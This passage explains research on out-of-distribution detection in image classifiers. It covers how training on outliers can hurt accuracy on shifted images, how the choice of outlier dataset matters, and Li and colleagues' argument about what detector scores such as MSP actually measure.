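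DUL (Decoupled Uncertainty Learning) tries to avoid the conflict by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network gives each class a positive number, and a class's probability is its share of the total. For a cat-or-dog classifier, the pairs (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give "cat" a probability of 90%, but the smaller total means that this probability is less certain. The detector uses this second kind of uncertainty, so DUL trains the network to increase it for outliers while keeping their class probabilities, which the classifier uses, nearly unchanged.

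The size of the conflict depends on how researchers train and test. When Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty weight in the Entropy method from zero to its highest setting, the error rate on noisy images rose from 9.55% to 18.53%. But with an energy-based method, the lightest penalty reduced the share of accepted novel images from 20.57% to 14.69% without raising the error rate, which was 9.46%. On ImageNet-200, Entropy lost only 0.09 points of accuracy on noisy images, but it also improved detection much less than on CIFAR-10.

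The choice of outliers may explain part of the damage on CIFAR-10. ImageNet-RC is a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet-1K, which contains dogs, ships and trucks, all of which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Unless someone removed these images, the training taught the network to be unsure about classes it was supposed to recognize. TIN-597 has less of this problem because *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang and colleagues) filtered out 203 classes related to CIFAR's. Five of the six rival methods that train on outliers lost less accuracy on noisy images with TIN-597 than with ImageNet-RC.

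Cleaner outliers don't remove the loss, however. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TIN-597 as the outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%.

Other training methods improve both classification and the detection of new classes. When Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix on ImageNet-1K, it raised the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.18% to 77.63% and ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%. It also raised accuracy on the pool that includes csID images. The conflict therefore seems to come from training a network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, rather than from detecting new classes.

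Shift detection conflicts with generalisation more directly if the detector relies on the classifier's outputs. Li and colleagues point out that designers try to keep those outputs the same when an image's appearance changes. Data augmentation such as AugMix has the same aim. The better this works, the harder it is to detect the change from the outputs. The DomainNet results fit this argument, since MSP was best at detecting the unseen style on which the classifier was least accurate. A separate detector, such as the one by Viviers and colleagues, can respond to a change that doesn't affect the classifier's outputs.

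### What the detector's score measures

Li and colleagues want researchers to decide, before choosing a method, whether to generalise to a shift or detect it. They expect many users to prefer a classifier that still works on noisy images, scans from another hospital or typed digits instead of handwritten ones. Users who want detection then have to decide whether to look for new classes or changes in appearance.

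Li and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors measure the wrong thing. MSP, for example, measures uncertainty about which known label is right, which can mislead when a photograph has several correct labels. A picture of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, all of which are known classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs in ImageNet. Although the photographs are in-distribution, classifiers were unusually uncertain about them, and uncertainty-based detectors distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

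Uncertainty about the label is a more suitable measure for failure detection, at least among known classes. This may be why MSP separates correctly labelled photographs from mislabelled ones better than Max-Logit or Energy does, even though it does very badly as a new-class detector on ImageNet-R.

Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate p(OOD|x), the probability that an image x comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x|OOD)/p(x), so someone has to decide which images the OOD distribution contains. If it includes drawings of known classes, such as a sketch of a dog, the sketch can get a high score. If it includes only new classes, the sketch has little or no probability under p(x|OOD), and the formula gives no reason to flag it.
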